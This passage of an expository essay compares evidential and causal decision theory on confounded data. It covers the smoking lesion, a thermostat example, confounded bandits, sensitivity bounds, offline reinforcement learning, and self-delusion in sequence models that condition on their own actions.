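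A reference class is the group whose frequencies someone applies to a single case. A woman deciding whether to smoke could use everyone in the log, only the people who share her urge, or only those who looked up the cancer statistics before deciding. People in a narrower class resemble her more closely, but the class has fewer rows, and the log may contain nobody who made the decision the way she is making it.

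*What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending EDT, makes this kind of argument about reasons for acting. If a woman doesn't smoke because she can't stand tobacco, that is good news about her health. But if she enjoys smoking and abstains only to avoid cancer, the news is neutral, because in the lesion story people like her get cancer as often as lifelong smokers do. The post therefore distinguishes observing that someone doesn't smoke from deciding not to smoke for one's health, and concludes that she should ignore cancer when deciding whether to smoke.

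Unlike Eells's defense, this one allows the evidentialist to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor foresees the choice whatever the agent's reasons, so the choice is still evidence about the prediction after conditioning on those reasons. Taking one box and also smoking would be an attractive combination, since *Functional Decision Theory* argues that the agent we would expect to do best does both.

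One commenter on the post compares a learner that adopts the frequencies of a biased study to someone who watches a man look into a bag and pick out the red balls, then wrongly infers that a ball drawn blindly will almost certainly be red.

This comparison explains why the frequencies don't apply, but not which probabilities should replace them. Dropping the correlation is right if a common cause produced it, but not if smoking causes cancer. We can't tell which is true from a log that doesn't record lesions. If smoking causes cancer, the person the program chooses for would still face a 27.5% risk from smoking, whatever the program itself is like.

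Causalists conclude that the evidentialist has brought in causal knowledge under another name. One commenter summarizes this as "No causes in—no causes out", and gives the example that fast sprinters tend to wear gold medals, although putting on a medal makes nobody faster. Another participant replies that the evidentialist can treat the decision to put on a medal as a separate event that is uncorrelated with speed. The causalist answers, using an example about a doctor, that anyone who writes down sensible rules for such "arbitrary" decisions will end up with the rules for interventions.

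Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, presses the same objection more formally. If an evidentialist may choose her conditional probabilities however she likes, she can set

Q(cancer | smoke) = P(cancer | do(smoke))

She will then agree with CDT without mentioning a tickle or a lesion. Vassend thinks no evidentialist would accept this as a solution, because a main historical motive for EDT was to keep decision theory free of causation, which its proponents considered metaphysically suspect. He argues that the debate has substance only if there are limits on how an evidentialist can justify her probabilities.

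The objection is weaker against evidentialists who don't share that motive. In the formula E[R | A=a, K], K can include the results of randomized trials or beliefs about how lesions work. But an evidentialist who relies on these can no longer value actions from a log without causal assumptions. She needs the same information as the causalist, and she can use the tickle or total-evidence argument to determine where it enters her calculation.

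### Leaving a system alone

Vassend goes on to describe ordinary problems, unrelated to Newcomb's, in which he thinks conditioning on confounders can't rescue EDT. Someone owns a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. She doesn't know how to repair it, so she should leave it alone. She might reason as follows:

- Leaving the computer alone will not change the probability that it works.
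- Anything she does to it will lower that probability.

Vassend argues that an evidentialist cannot accept both claims. A thermostat example with the same structure as his formal one makes the reason easier to see. Suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild, and a house is comfortable only if the heater is on when it is cold and off when it is mild. The thermostat sets the heater correctly on 95% of days. A person who can't tell whether it is cold or mild can force the heater on, force it off, or leave it to the thermostat. If she forces it either way, the house is comfortable on 50% of days.

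EDT represents all three options in a single probability distribution. The overall probability of comfort is therefore an average over what she might do:

P(comfort) = Σₐ P(comfort | a) · P(a)

If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will interfere, her overall probability of comfort is 0.9 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0.5, or 90.5%. Leaving the heater alone then raises the probability of comfort from 90.5% to 95%, contrary to the first claim. Any nonzero chance of interfering puts the overall probability below 95%, because the average then includes the 50% chance of comfort if she interferes.

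Conditioning on a confounder doesn't help, because the same formula applies within each group that the confounder defines. Also, nothing in the example links the person's decision to the weather, so there is no plausible confounder and no misleading correlation of the kind the tickle defense removes.

CDT avoids the difficulty by keeping two distributions, one for the thermostat running by itself and another for what happens after an intervention. Leaving the thermostat alone changes nothing by definition, so the probability of comfort stays at 95%.

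Vassend's proof has an exception that he does not mention. If the person is certain to leave the heater alone, both claims can be true under EDT, because only one term in the average has any weight. His result therefore applies only to people who give some probability to interfering, which naturally describes someone who hasn't decided yet.

An evidentialist can reply that she doesn't need the first claim. She recommends leaving the heater alone because 95% is more than 50%, whatever her overall probability is. Vassend considers this reply and objects that she then can't set her overall probability to the observed frequency of 95%. She would have to estimate her own future behavior before forming a view about anything she might influence. That is awkward, but the observed frequency comes from days when nobody touched the heater, so it seems reasonable to use it as the probability of comfort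 given that she doesn't touch it. Her choice is correct either way. Vassend has a stronger case when he says that EDT does not capture why people leave such systems alone.

In a log of the thermostat's behavior, the house is comfortable on 95% of the days when the heater is on and on 95% of the days when it is off. A learner that averages the payoffs for each position will expect comfort on 95% of days from either one, but if it fixes the heater in one position, it will get comfort on 50%. In the diagram with an intervention node, the node's idle setting leaves the thermostat in control of the heater, and the value of that setting is the average of all payoffs in the log. In the smoking log, that average is −10.8, so leaving people to their habits is better than a ban and worse than making everyone smoke.

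### Using an intended action as evidence

The thermostat does better than a fixed setting because its choices carry information about the weather. Human choices can also carry information about hidden conditions, even when what they reveal is that the person is about to make a mistake. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl based a decision rule on this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015). They knew of no earlier work that explicitly studied unobserved confounding in bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, such as slot machines, with unknown payout rates.

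Their example is a casino with two machines. Each gambler is equally likely to be drunk or sober, and the machines' lights are equally likely to be blinking or not. Neither the gamblers nor the experimenters realize that these two facts together determine which machine a gambler is drawn to. The casino does, and it sets the payout rates accordingly. An asterisk marks the machine that gamblers choose when left to themselves:

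| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Each machine pays out 30% of the time when inspectors assign gamblers to machines at random, but only 15% of the time when gamblers follow their own inclinations. The machines would therefore look equally good in both a log of ordinary play and a randomized trial. Standard bandit algorithms also do no better than chance at finding the better machine.

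But in every column of the table, the machine without the asterisk pays more. A gambler who notices which machine she is about to play and then plays the other one will win 45% of the time. She doesn't need to know whether she is drunk or what the lights are doing, because her inclination already reflects the relevant combination of the two.

Write I for the action an agent is about to take and Rₐ for the payoff she would get from action a. The rule, which Bareinboim and colleagues call the regret decision criterion, is to choose the action that maximizes

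E[Rₐ | I=i] = Σₛ P(s | i) · E[R | s, a]

The weights on the hidden states depend on what the agent is inclined to do, so they differ from the weights in both the EDT and CDT sums. Evidentialists and causalists can still both accept the rule. A causal agent who knows her inclination should include it in her beliefs about the hidden state. An evidentialist can treat the inclination as Eells treats the urge, provided that her final choice gives no further evidence about the hidden state once she knows her inclination. In the smoking log, the rule gives the same figures as Jeffrey's test and recommends smoking whichever way a person leans.

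To apply the rule, a learner needs two kinds of estimate. The payoff from following an inclination comes straight from the log, where people did what they were inclined to do. The payoff from going against it does not appear there. With two actions, a randomized trial supplies enough information to work it out. Half the gamblers lean toward machine 1 and win 15% of the time when they play it, while machine 1 pays 30% across all gamblers in the trial. If x is the rate at which it pays gamblers who lean toward machine 2, then

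0.30 = 0.5 · 0.15 + 0.5 · x

and x is 45%. With more than two actions, there are too many unknowns for this calculation. Bareinboim and colleagues instead propose interrupting agents just before they act, recording what they intended, and randomizing the action separately for each intention.

They tested the rule in simulations of 1,000 plays, each repeated 1,000 times, using three versions of Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm that tries each option according to how likely it is to be the best. One version ignored the player's inclination, and another treated it as an ordinary piece of recorded context. Their own version also used the log to estimate the payoff from following the inclination, and favored the action that looked better under the rule. The table gives the average regret, which is how many wins a player gave up compared with someone who knew about the drink and the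 lights:

| | Ignores inclination | Inclination as context | Inclination and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casino described above | 150.5 | 11.0 | 0.9 |
| Second casino | 83.6 | 13.4 | 4.7 |

In the second casino's log of ordinary play, players win 40% of the time on machine 1 and only 15% on machine 2, but in the trial, where machines are assigned at random, machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% to 35%. Going against one's inclination is again the best policy, with a 45% chance of winning.

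Most of the improvement in both casinos comes from taking the inclination into account. Adding the log helps less, mainly because the algorithm no longer has to learn from scratch what happens when players follow their inclinations. The simulations make the task easy in one way: players observe their inclinations without error and are inclined toward a machine exactly when the other one is better. In most real settings, an inclination would be a less reliable guide to the better action.

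In 2017, Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim extended the approach to problems with any number of actions. Their method combines logs, randomized trials and the agent's own experience of acting with or against its intentions. It also uses what the agent learns under one intention to improve its estimates for others, giving more weight to the less variable estimates.

A program that computes its choice from a log has no informative inclination of its own, because the hidden state does not influence what it chooses. It could use a person's inclination instead. For example, a hospital system might ask a doctor to enter her intended prescription before showing its recommendation, and then treat her answer as evidence about whatever she noticed in the patient. She would have to answer as she would have without the system, because her intentions would reveal less about the patient if she began to anticipate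 its advice.

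## Estimating the causal value from a confounded log

A hospital can start recording doctors' intentions, but its existing records will still lack them. Suppose the smoking log is finished and nobody recorded the lesion. The log then shows only that 88 of 320 smokers and 52 of 680 non-smokers got cancer, which isn't enough for the learner to compute the adjusted cancer rate of 14%.

### Bounds without further assumptions

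The log still rules out some answers. If everyone had to smoke, the 320 people who smoked anyway would fare as they did in the log, and 88 of them would get cancer. The log doesn't show how many of the 680 non-smokers would get cancer if they smoked. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 680, so the total lies between 88 and 768 in 1,000. If everyone had to refrain, the 52 non-smokers with cancer would still get it, and so would anywhere from 0 to 320 of the smokers, so the total lies between 52 and 372 in 1,000.

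| | Cancer rate | Bounds on the value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone smokes | 8.8% to 76.8% | −66.8 to 1.2 | −4 |
| Everyone refrains | 5.2% to 37.2% | −37.2 to −5.2 | −14 |

The two ranges of values overlap, so we cannot tell from the log which action is better. Smoking could be better by as much as 38.4 or worse by as much as 61.6.

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. If the payoff from action a always lies between l and h, then

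P(a) · E[R | A=a] + (1 − P(a)) · l ≤ E[R | do(a)] ≤ P(a) · E[R | A=a] + (1 − P(a)) · h

For smoking, l is −90 and h is 10. A longer log does not narrow these bounds, because the log would be the same whether smoking would have given cancer to every non-smoker or to none of them.

As Azizi, Boeken and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leveraging diverse offline data in POMDPs with unobserved confounders*, the width of the bounds depends only on how often people took the action. Here it is 68 percentage points for smoking, which 68% of people avoided, and 32 points for refraining. With two actions, the widths always add up to 100 points, so these bounds can never show that smoking affects cancer, because "no effect" always fits the data. We could conclude from the log that smoking is the better choice only if smoking were worth more than 71.6, on a scale where cancer is worth −100.

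### Limiting the influence of the hidden cause

An analyst who can't observe the lesion may still have some idea of how strongly it could influence smoking. In the full data, the odds of smoking are 4 to 1 for people with the lesion and 1 to 4 for people without it, an odds ratio of 16. The sensitivity limit, Γ, is the largest odds ratio the analyst allows for any hidden cause. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) defines the bounds on the causal value as the narrowest range that fits both the data and this limit.

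Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a limit of this form. For a yes-or-no outcome such as cancer, it has a simple consequence. If the non-smokers had smoked, their odds of cancer would have been within a factor of Γ of the smokers' odds, which are 88 to 232, or 0.38. With Γ = 2, their odds would lie between 0.19 and 0.76, which means a cancer rate between 15.9% and 43.1%. Averaging this with the smokers' own 27.5% gives an overall rate between 19.6% and 38.1% if everyone smoked. The same calculation for other limits gives:

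| Γ | Value of smoking | Value of refraining | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.5 | −7.65 | Refrain |
| 1.5 | −23.5 to −12.5 | −8.7 to −6.9 | Refrain |
| 2 | −28.1 to −9.6 | −9.7 to −6.5 | Undecided |
| 5 | −43.3 to −3.6 | −14.6 to −5.7 | Undecided |
| 16 | −57.2 to −0.4 | −23.4 to −5.4 | Undecided |
| No limit | −66.8 to 1.2 | −37.2 to −5.2 | Undecided |

The actual values, −4 and −14, fall inside the bounds only when Γ is at least 4.6. An analyst who sets Γ at 1.5 gets two narrow ranges that miss the actual values, and concludes that people should refrain. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* advises trusting an estimate when its range is narrow, but a narrow range can be wrong if the assumed limit, Γ, is too low.

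No value of Γ would lead the analyst to recommend smoking, because every range includes the log averages, which favor refraining. At most, this kind of analysis can leave the analyst with no recommendation.

The limit has to come from outside the data. Namkoong and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the decisions, such as the doctors, and finding the value of Γ at which a conclusion stops holding. For the smoking log, that value is just under 2, so the advice to refrain is unreliable if a hidden cause could double the odds of smoking.

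### Other logs and small trials

We can answer the question without assuming any limit on the hidden cause if we have logs from places with different habits. Suppose two more towns have the same share of people with the lesion and the same cancer rates in each group. In one, cigarettes are free, and 95% of people with the lesion and 90% of the others smoke. In the other, a heavy tax cuts these rates to 10% and 5%. Each town has 1,000 people, and neither records the lesion.

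In the town with free cigarettes, 131 of 910 smokers get cancer. Only 90 people refrain, so the cancer rate if everyone smoked is between 13.1% and 22.1%, and the value of smoking is between −12.1 and −3.1. In the taxed town, 128 of 940 non-smokers get cancer, so by the same reasoning the value of refraining is between −18.8 and −12.8. Even the lowest value for smoking is now higher than the highest value for refraining.

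Azizi and colleagues combine logs in the same way, keeping the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound for each action. For a problem with two actions and two equally likely hidden states, they prove that two logs can make the bounds arbitrarily narrow if each behavior policy concentrates on a different action. Several logs from experts who all make the same good choices would narrow the bounds much less.

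The town is an instrumental variable here, meaning that it shifts the action but affects the payoff only through the action. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) tests a method based on such variables in simulations with 12,000 cases. Under strong confounding, agreement between a standard tree-based regression's choices and the benchmark fell to about 57%. The instrument-based methods stayed close to the best worst-case rule, although that rule also did worse as the bounds widened.

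Liao and colleagues try to recover the causal values exactly by combining logs that are not sufficient on their own. Besides instruments, they use proxies, recorded variables that carry information about the hidden cause. Their method requires that the proxies reflect the hidden cause in enough detail and that the analyst knows which mechanisms differ between the places the logs come from. For example, if the taxed town also had cleaner air, the calculation above would give the wrong bounds.

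A small randomized trial needs weaker assumptions. If researchers assigned 100 people to smoke and 100 to refrain, they could expect about 14 cancer cases in each group. With exactly that result, a 95% confidence interval for the advantage of smoking would run from 0.4 to 19.6. Because this interval excludes zero, 200 random assignments could show whether smoking has the higher value, which a million rows of the original log would leave unresolved. This trial would be unethical with cigarettes, but companies routinely randomize which items they recommend.

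### Weighting by logged probabilities

Sometimes the log itself contains a randomized experiment. If a program chose each action at random, with probabilities b(a | x) that depended only on the recorded context, a learner can estimate the value of a new policy π by importance sampling, which reweights the payoffs:

estimated value of π = (1/n) Σᵢ Rᵢ · π(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / b(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

Cases in which the program took an unusual action get more weight because they also represent similar cases in which it took a different action. The overlap condition requires every action that π might take to have a positive probability under b.

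Suppose a program had assigned smoking with 80% probability to people whose test showed the lesion and 20% probability to the others, and had saved the test results. To estimate the cancer rate if everyone were made to smoke, we count each smoker with the lesion 1/0.8 = 1.25 times and each smoker without it 1/0.2 = 5 times. The 80 cancer cases among smokers with the lesion then count as 100, and the 8 among smokers without it count as 40, for a total of 140 cases in 1,000 people, or 14%.

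Now suppose the program used the test results but the log omits them. A learner that estimates the probability of smoking from this log gets 32% for everyone and counts each smoker 3.125 times. The 88 cases become 275, and the estimate returns to 27.5%, because dividing by 32% instead of the 80% or 20% that the program used keeps the evidential weights. If the program had saved the probability it used in each case, the estimate would be right even without the test results. Doctors don't record such probabilities, and a doctor who always treats the patients who look sickest leaves no overlap between treated and untreated patients.

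### Confounding over many decisions

The weights multiply over successive decisions. If the logged program chose between two actions by tossing a coin and the policy always takes one of them, only one in 1,024 ten-step records matches the policy, and that record gets a weight of 1,024. In experiments by Namkoong and colleagues, limited overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

Confounding also accumulates over steps. In one example, a hidden coin determines the payoff, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With Γ = 2, the agent takes action 1 at each step with a probability of 59% after heads and 41% after tails. Among the records in which it took action 1 ten times, heads is 32 times as common as tails. A learner would conclude from these records that always taking action 1 has an expected payoff of 0.97. The correct value is 0.5, because the actions have no effect. *A Survey of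 Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that when hidden causes can influence every decision, the bounds widen exponentially with the number of steps and become useless after a few.

Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where a hidden cause directly influences a single, known decision. Their main example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When a patient arrives, a doctor may decide whether to give antibiotics partly based on unrecorded conditions, and the care team then follows standard protocols.

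They tested this in a five-step simulator with confounding only at the first step. Giving antibiotics immediately was the better policy, but ordinary weighting exaggerated its advantage. When the true odds ratio was 5, their bounds showed that antibiotics were better for any assumed limit on the ratio up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales each payoff by the worst factor without requiring the probabilities to add up to one, showed this only for limits up to 1.75.

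In a second simulation, clinicians chose whether to give a speech device to children with autism who had started with therapy. Ordinary weighting ranked this adaptive plan above using the device throughout, although the adaptive plan was worse. With a limit of 2, the bounds showed that confounding could explain all of its apparent advantage. The method gave useful answers in both simulations, but the sepsis case was easier because estimates from the log already ranked the policies correctly.

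We can't check the answer this way with real records. The economics survey describes an application to intensive-care data that set the limit between 1.4 and 2.5. The recommended treatment for sepsis shifted from fluids toward drugs that raise blood pressure, which agrees with earlier clinical reviews. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a trial of the policy.

### Worst-case learning in grids and video games

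*Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2024) extends Manski's bounds to long sequences by building them into the Bellman equation, without assuming any limit on the hidden cause. When the logged action matches the one under evaluation, the method uses the observed payoff and next state. Otherwise, the lower bound assumes the smallest possible payoff and a move to the worst state, and the upper bound assumes the largest possible payoff and a move to the best state. Zhang and Bareinboim prove that these bounds can't be improved without further assumptions.

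The test environment is a small grid in which wind pushes the agent around. The logged agent can observe the wind, but the log doesn't record it. With 50,000 samples, Q-learning and two other standard methods incorrectly estimated the value of a policy that ignores the wind, while the bounds contained its true value. The bounds also held in a second test, where the logged agent never tried some of the actions under evaluation.

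Such bounds can be very wide. If there is only one recorded state and the logged agent took the action under evaluation half the time, the bounds cover half of the values possible in principle, however long the sequence is.

Li and colleagues turned the lower bound into a learning algorithm, Causal-DQN, in 2025. For each row in the log, it updates the estimates of all actions, not only the one taken:

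target for the logged action = r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(x′, a′)

target for every other action = l + γ · min over states z of maxₐ′ Q(z, a′)

The main experiment extended the masked Pong test to twelve Atari games and compared Causal-DQN with the same three kinds of standard network. Each learner trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over five runs:

| | Expert | Plays masked game | Standard, on recordings | With memory, on recordings | Causal-DQN |
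|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | −20.4 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | −6.9 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 131 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 484 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 165 | 980 |
| Mean of 12 games (random play = 0, expert = 1) | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the expert in seven games. The differences are large but may not be due to how it handles confounding. In Breakout, the mask hid only the score and remaining lives, which should have little effect on which move is best, yet the standard networks failed there too. Causal-DQN also assumes the worst-case value for any action the expert rarely took, which pushes it toward copying the expert. The comparison doesn't include a learner that only imitates the expert, so it can't show whether the differences come from handling confounding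 or from copying. The detailed version of the algorithm mixes some random actions into the data, which makes the log partly experimental.

With a second, mostly stronger expert, Causal-DQN's mean score fell to 0.55 of the expert's, still above the standard networks, which scored about zero. In Boxing, Causal-DQN did worse than random play because this expert fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered. When Li and colleagues masked the other half, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

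### Choosing within the bounds

Bounds alone don't determine which action to take, so a learner needs a further rule. Causal-DQN maximizes the worst case, a rule called maximin. *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability* (2026) applies the same rule to a related problem. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) notes that researchers often call optimizing such bounds "confounding-robust policy learning". Maximin is appealing because the chosen policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as its lower bound if the assumptions hold.

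In the original smoking log, maximin favors a ban, because refraining is worth at least −37.2 and smoking could be worth as little as −66.8. This is partly because more people refrained than smoked, which leaves less of the value of refraining unknown. If the planner could also leave people to their habits, maximin would recommend that instead, since it is known from the log to yield −10.8. Maximin would still not select the best option, which is to make everyone smoke.

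A learner can also use the upper bound. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses it to give a simulated robot extra rewards for reaching states that might be valuable according to the log. These rewards are meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Across 18 tasks with missing sensor readings, the median score was 9% higher than the same learner's without the extra rewards. The method had the best score in eight tasks, but a learner with memory did far better in several others.

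Neither EDT nor CDT requires optimism or pessimism of this kind. An evidentialist who sees herself as one of the people in the log uses its averages and doesn't smoke. A causal decision theorist weights each causal explanation by its probability, as she judges it. Suppose she thinks that either a hidden lesion causes both smoking and cancer, or smoking causes all the extra cancer among smokers. Smoking is better by 10 under the lesion explanation and worse by 9.85 under the other, so she should smoke if she thinks the lesion explanation is at least 49.6% likely.

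## Agents and sequence models that condition on their own past actions

Bounds, weights and extra logs help a learner interpret records of how others acted. But even a model with exactly the right probabilities for such a record can make an error called self-delusion once it starts to act. It treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden state of the world, as if someone in the record had chosen them.

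### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain self-delusion with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from a record of the expert's choices and what she found, but the record does not include θ, the prize's location.

This model predicts the expert as well as anyone could without knowing θ. Before she acts, it gives each box a 50% chance. Once she chooses box 1, it correctly predicts the prize with certainty, because she knows where the prize is.

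Now suppose the model imitates the expert by sampling a box from its own prediction, which is equivalent to tossing a fair coin, and gets box 1. If the model conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it again predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2. It would have been just as certain if it had sampled box 2.

Let o be what the model finds in the box. The two ways of updating its beliefs are:

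Conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), which is the expert's policy. It equals one if the prize is in the chosen box and zero otherwise, so a model that keeps this factor rules out the other box as soon as it has chosen. After the model picks box 1, its probability that the prize is there is:

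| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening the box | 1 | 1/2 |
| After finding the prize | 1 | 1 |
| After finding the frog | Undefined (0/0) | 0 |

The frog turns up half the time. The conditioning model gave this outcome a probability of zero, so its formula then breaks down.

The mistake can be costly. Suppose the prize is worth $100, and the model can take $60 instead of opening a box. If it conditions on its own pick, it estimates that opening either box is worth $100 and turns down the $60, but it wins only $50 on average. The $100 is the conditional value of opening a box, and the $50 is the interventional value. An evidentialist who knew that she had picked by tossing a coin would also expect $50.

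The intervention gives 1/2 only because the prize is in place before anyone picks a box. If choosing a box caused the prize to appear in it, then do(a) would also make the prize certain. If the model's input included the prize's location, conditioning and intervening would give the same prediction, because the model's choice would add no information about θ.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) illustrates the same problem with the example of a stock trader who relies on intuition or private data. A model trained on her trades without that information learns that they make money. When it generates its own trades, it predicts a profit whichever trades it makes.

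### When the evidence is noisy

In the box game, one look inside corrects the error, but when outcomes are noisy, the model can remain wrong for much longer. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others pay 25% of the time. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model has all these figures but is not told which arm is best.

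After its first pull, the model's probability that the arm it pulled is the best one is:

| | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pull | 20% | 20% |
| After the pull, before the result | 60% | 20% |
| If the arm pays | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| If the arm does not pay | 33.3% | 7.7% |

When the model conditions on its own pulls, even a failure makes the arm look better than it did before the pull. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies that arm's odds against any other arm by six. A failure divides those odds by only three, so every pull at least doubles them. When the model treats its pulls as interventions, only their outcomes change the odds.

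Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times, for 20 rounds each, with arm 1 as the best arm. In the three conditioning runs, the model settled mainly on a different arm each time (3, 1 and 2). In the run where it settled on arm 3, it pulled that arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, although the machine paid out only five times. In the three intervening runs, the model tried several arms first, and 14 of its 15 pulls across the runs' last five rounds were on arm 1.

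These runs illustrate the problem, but three per method are too few to show how often conditioning leads to the wrong arm. The choices also look too consistent for the stated rule. In one run, the model pulled the same arm 18 times in a row. A model that copies this expert can't choose any arm with a probability above 60%, so it would do this at most about once in 10,000 attempts. The runs may have used a sharper rule than the paper describes. The calculation of the odds is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the runs.

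A model using the interventional method can choose its next action by sampling a guess about the hidden state from its current beliefs and acting as the expert would if that guess were true. This is Thompson sampling, the bandit algorithm from the casino example with the drunk gamblers. Ortega and colleagues derive it from the rule that past actions count as interventions, and note that it converges to the expert's policy under broad conditions.

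### Self-delusion and confounded data

In a footnote, Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion unrelated to observational confounding, which arises in the data a learner receives. The two errors occur at different points. A statistician who reads the smoking log as showing the effect of smoking makes a mistake about other people's actions, and she can do so without acting herself. In the box game, the model's probabilities for the expert's behavior are all correct, and it goes wrong only when it substitutes its own choice for the expert's.

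Calling the two problems "unrelated" still seems too strong. In both, a hidden cause influences the recorded action and the outcome, and the learner keeps the factor P(a | θ) when it should drop it. Recording the hidden cause would solve both. The main difference is that self-delusion can recur at every step, with each new action adding more false evidence, as happens on the slot machine.

Neither error shows up when we test predictions on more data of the same kind. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes this point about world models, networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. A network trained on confounded logs can fit them by attributing an effect to the wrong variable, and its prediction error will not reveal this. Similarly, the box model would pass any test of how well it predicts the expert.

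### Factual and counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a way to train a network that avoids self-delusion, provided that an expert is available during training. Each training episode begins with a new hidden state, which the expert sees and the network does not. The network then receives two kinds of lesson:

- In **factual teaching**, the network predicts the next observation and loses points according to how improbable it considered what actually happened.
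- In **counterfactual teaching**, the network predicts the expert's action and then draws its own action from that prediction. Its own action becomes part of the history. The expert then reveals what she would have done in the same situation, and the network loses points according to how improbable it considered her answer. The action it took itself carries no penalty.

The box game shows why this works. In 1,000 training episodes, a network that picks at random chooses box 1 about 500 times and finds the prize there about 250 times, so it learns to predict a 50% chance of finding the prize there. If it trained instead on 1,000 recorded episodes of the expert's play, box 1 would contain the prize every time she opened it, and the network would learn to predict a 100% chance.

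Counterfactual teaching also covers situations that the expert never gets into. Suppose the game allows a second try. When the network finds the frog in box 1, the expert says she would open box 2, and the network learns to do the same. The network can't learn this from the expert's own record, because she never opens a box with a frog in it.

Ortega and colleagues prove that both kinds of prediction converge to probabilities that treat all the network's past actions as interventions, if the network is flexible enough to represent the best solution. This holds for the same reason that a learner can safely average the outcomes in a log of its own choices. The proof requires the training algorithm to treat each action the network draws as a fixed input, without adjusting the network through that action's effects on later losses.

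An earlier method, DAgger, also asks an expert to comment on the learner's own attempts. It does so to prepare the learner for situations that the expert's demonstrations don't cover, and its advantage over ordinary imitation shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. With a hidden state, the learner needs the expert's comments for a different reason, because the bias remains no matter how much data the learner has.

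### Learning from recorded demonstrations

A fixed set of demonstrations can provide factual lessons but not counterfactual ones. Suppose the expert opened box 2 in a recorded episode, and the network, replaying it, picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1, so the episode can't continue. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 would supply an outcome, but the prize may have been in a different box in that recording. In the box game, the prize would always be in a different box, and the network would always find it after switching.

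More recordings don't help, because in all of them the expert's action depends on the hidden state. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the possible confounders, and in 2021 they regarded building these into training as an open problem. Self-delusion and confounding in the data become the same problem here, because the network must predict the effects of its own action but has only a confounded log to learn them from.

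A popular way to use recordings is to ask a sequence model for the actions that go with a high return, meaning a high total payoff. Ortega and colleagues warn that this can also cause self-delusion, because choosing the return is itself an action. Suppose an expert sailor knows the forecast. On calm days she sails, for a return of 10, and on stormy days she stays ashore, for a return of 2. Calm and stormy days are equally common, and sailing in a storm would return −20. If a model of her behavior doesn't have the forecast and we ask it for a return of 10, it will always sail, because she earned 10 only by sailing. But the request doesn't change the weather, so the model would average −5. Staying ashore every day would average 2, assuming it also returns 2 on calm days.

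### Language models

Ortega and colleagues open their paper with an imagined chat in which a fast-food assistant mentions cheeseburgers and the customer replies that the menu has tacos instead. The assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it mentions cheeseburgers again. According to them, the model treats its earlier sentence about cheeseburgers as if someone who knew the menu had written it.

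A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The hidden state can include the writer's intentions and knowledge. Each token that a person wrote in the conversation is evidence about this state, while tokens the model wrote should count only as interventions.

Since nobody knows in advance who will write which part of a conversation, a model would have to learn every token both as an observation and as an intervention. This greatly increases what there is to learn. Three binary symbols can form 8 histories, but 64 if each symbol can take either form. Ortega and colleagues also warn that if a model's own text is included in its next round of training data, the model will confirm its earlier mistakes.

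The two updates differ little when the conversation gives clear evidence about the hidden state. For example, if a customer pastes the whole menu into the chat, the model's earlier guess should make little difference. The error is most serious when the context is ambiguous and the model can't collect more information.

This analysis concerns models trained to predict recorded text. A model that also trains on the results of its own outputs gets some data on what follows its actions, so it should make the error less often. Whether today's models make the error is an empirical question that an imagined conversation can't settle.

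*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers, the networks behind most language models, trained to predict the interactions of agents. It finds that the trained network represents each agent's beliefs separately. Replacing these beliefs with those from another sequence made the network predict that sequence's next token. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between no effect and the network's normal accuracy. The network thus uses these beliefs to make predictions, so a false belief about the hidden state could plausibly affect everything it writes next. The experiment did not test whether the network forms false beliefs from tokens it generated itself.

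### Evidence from the next action or the whole plan

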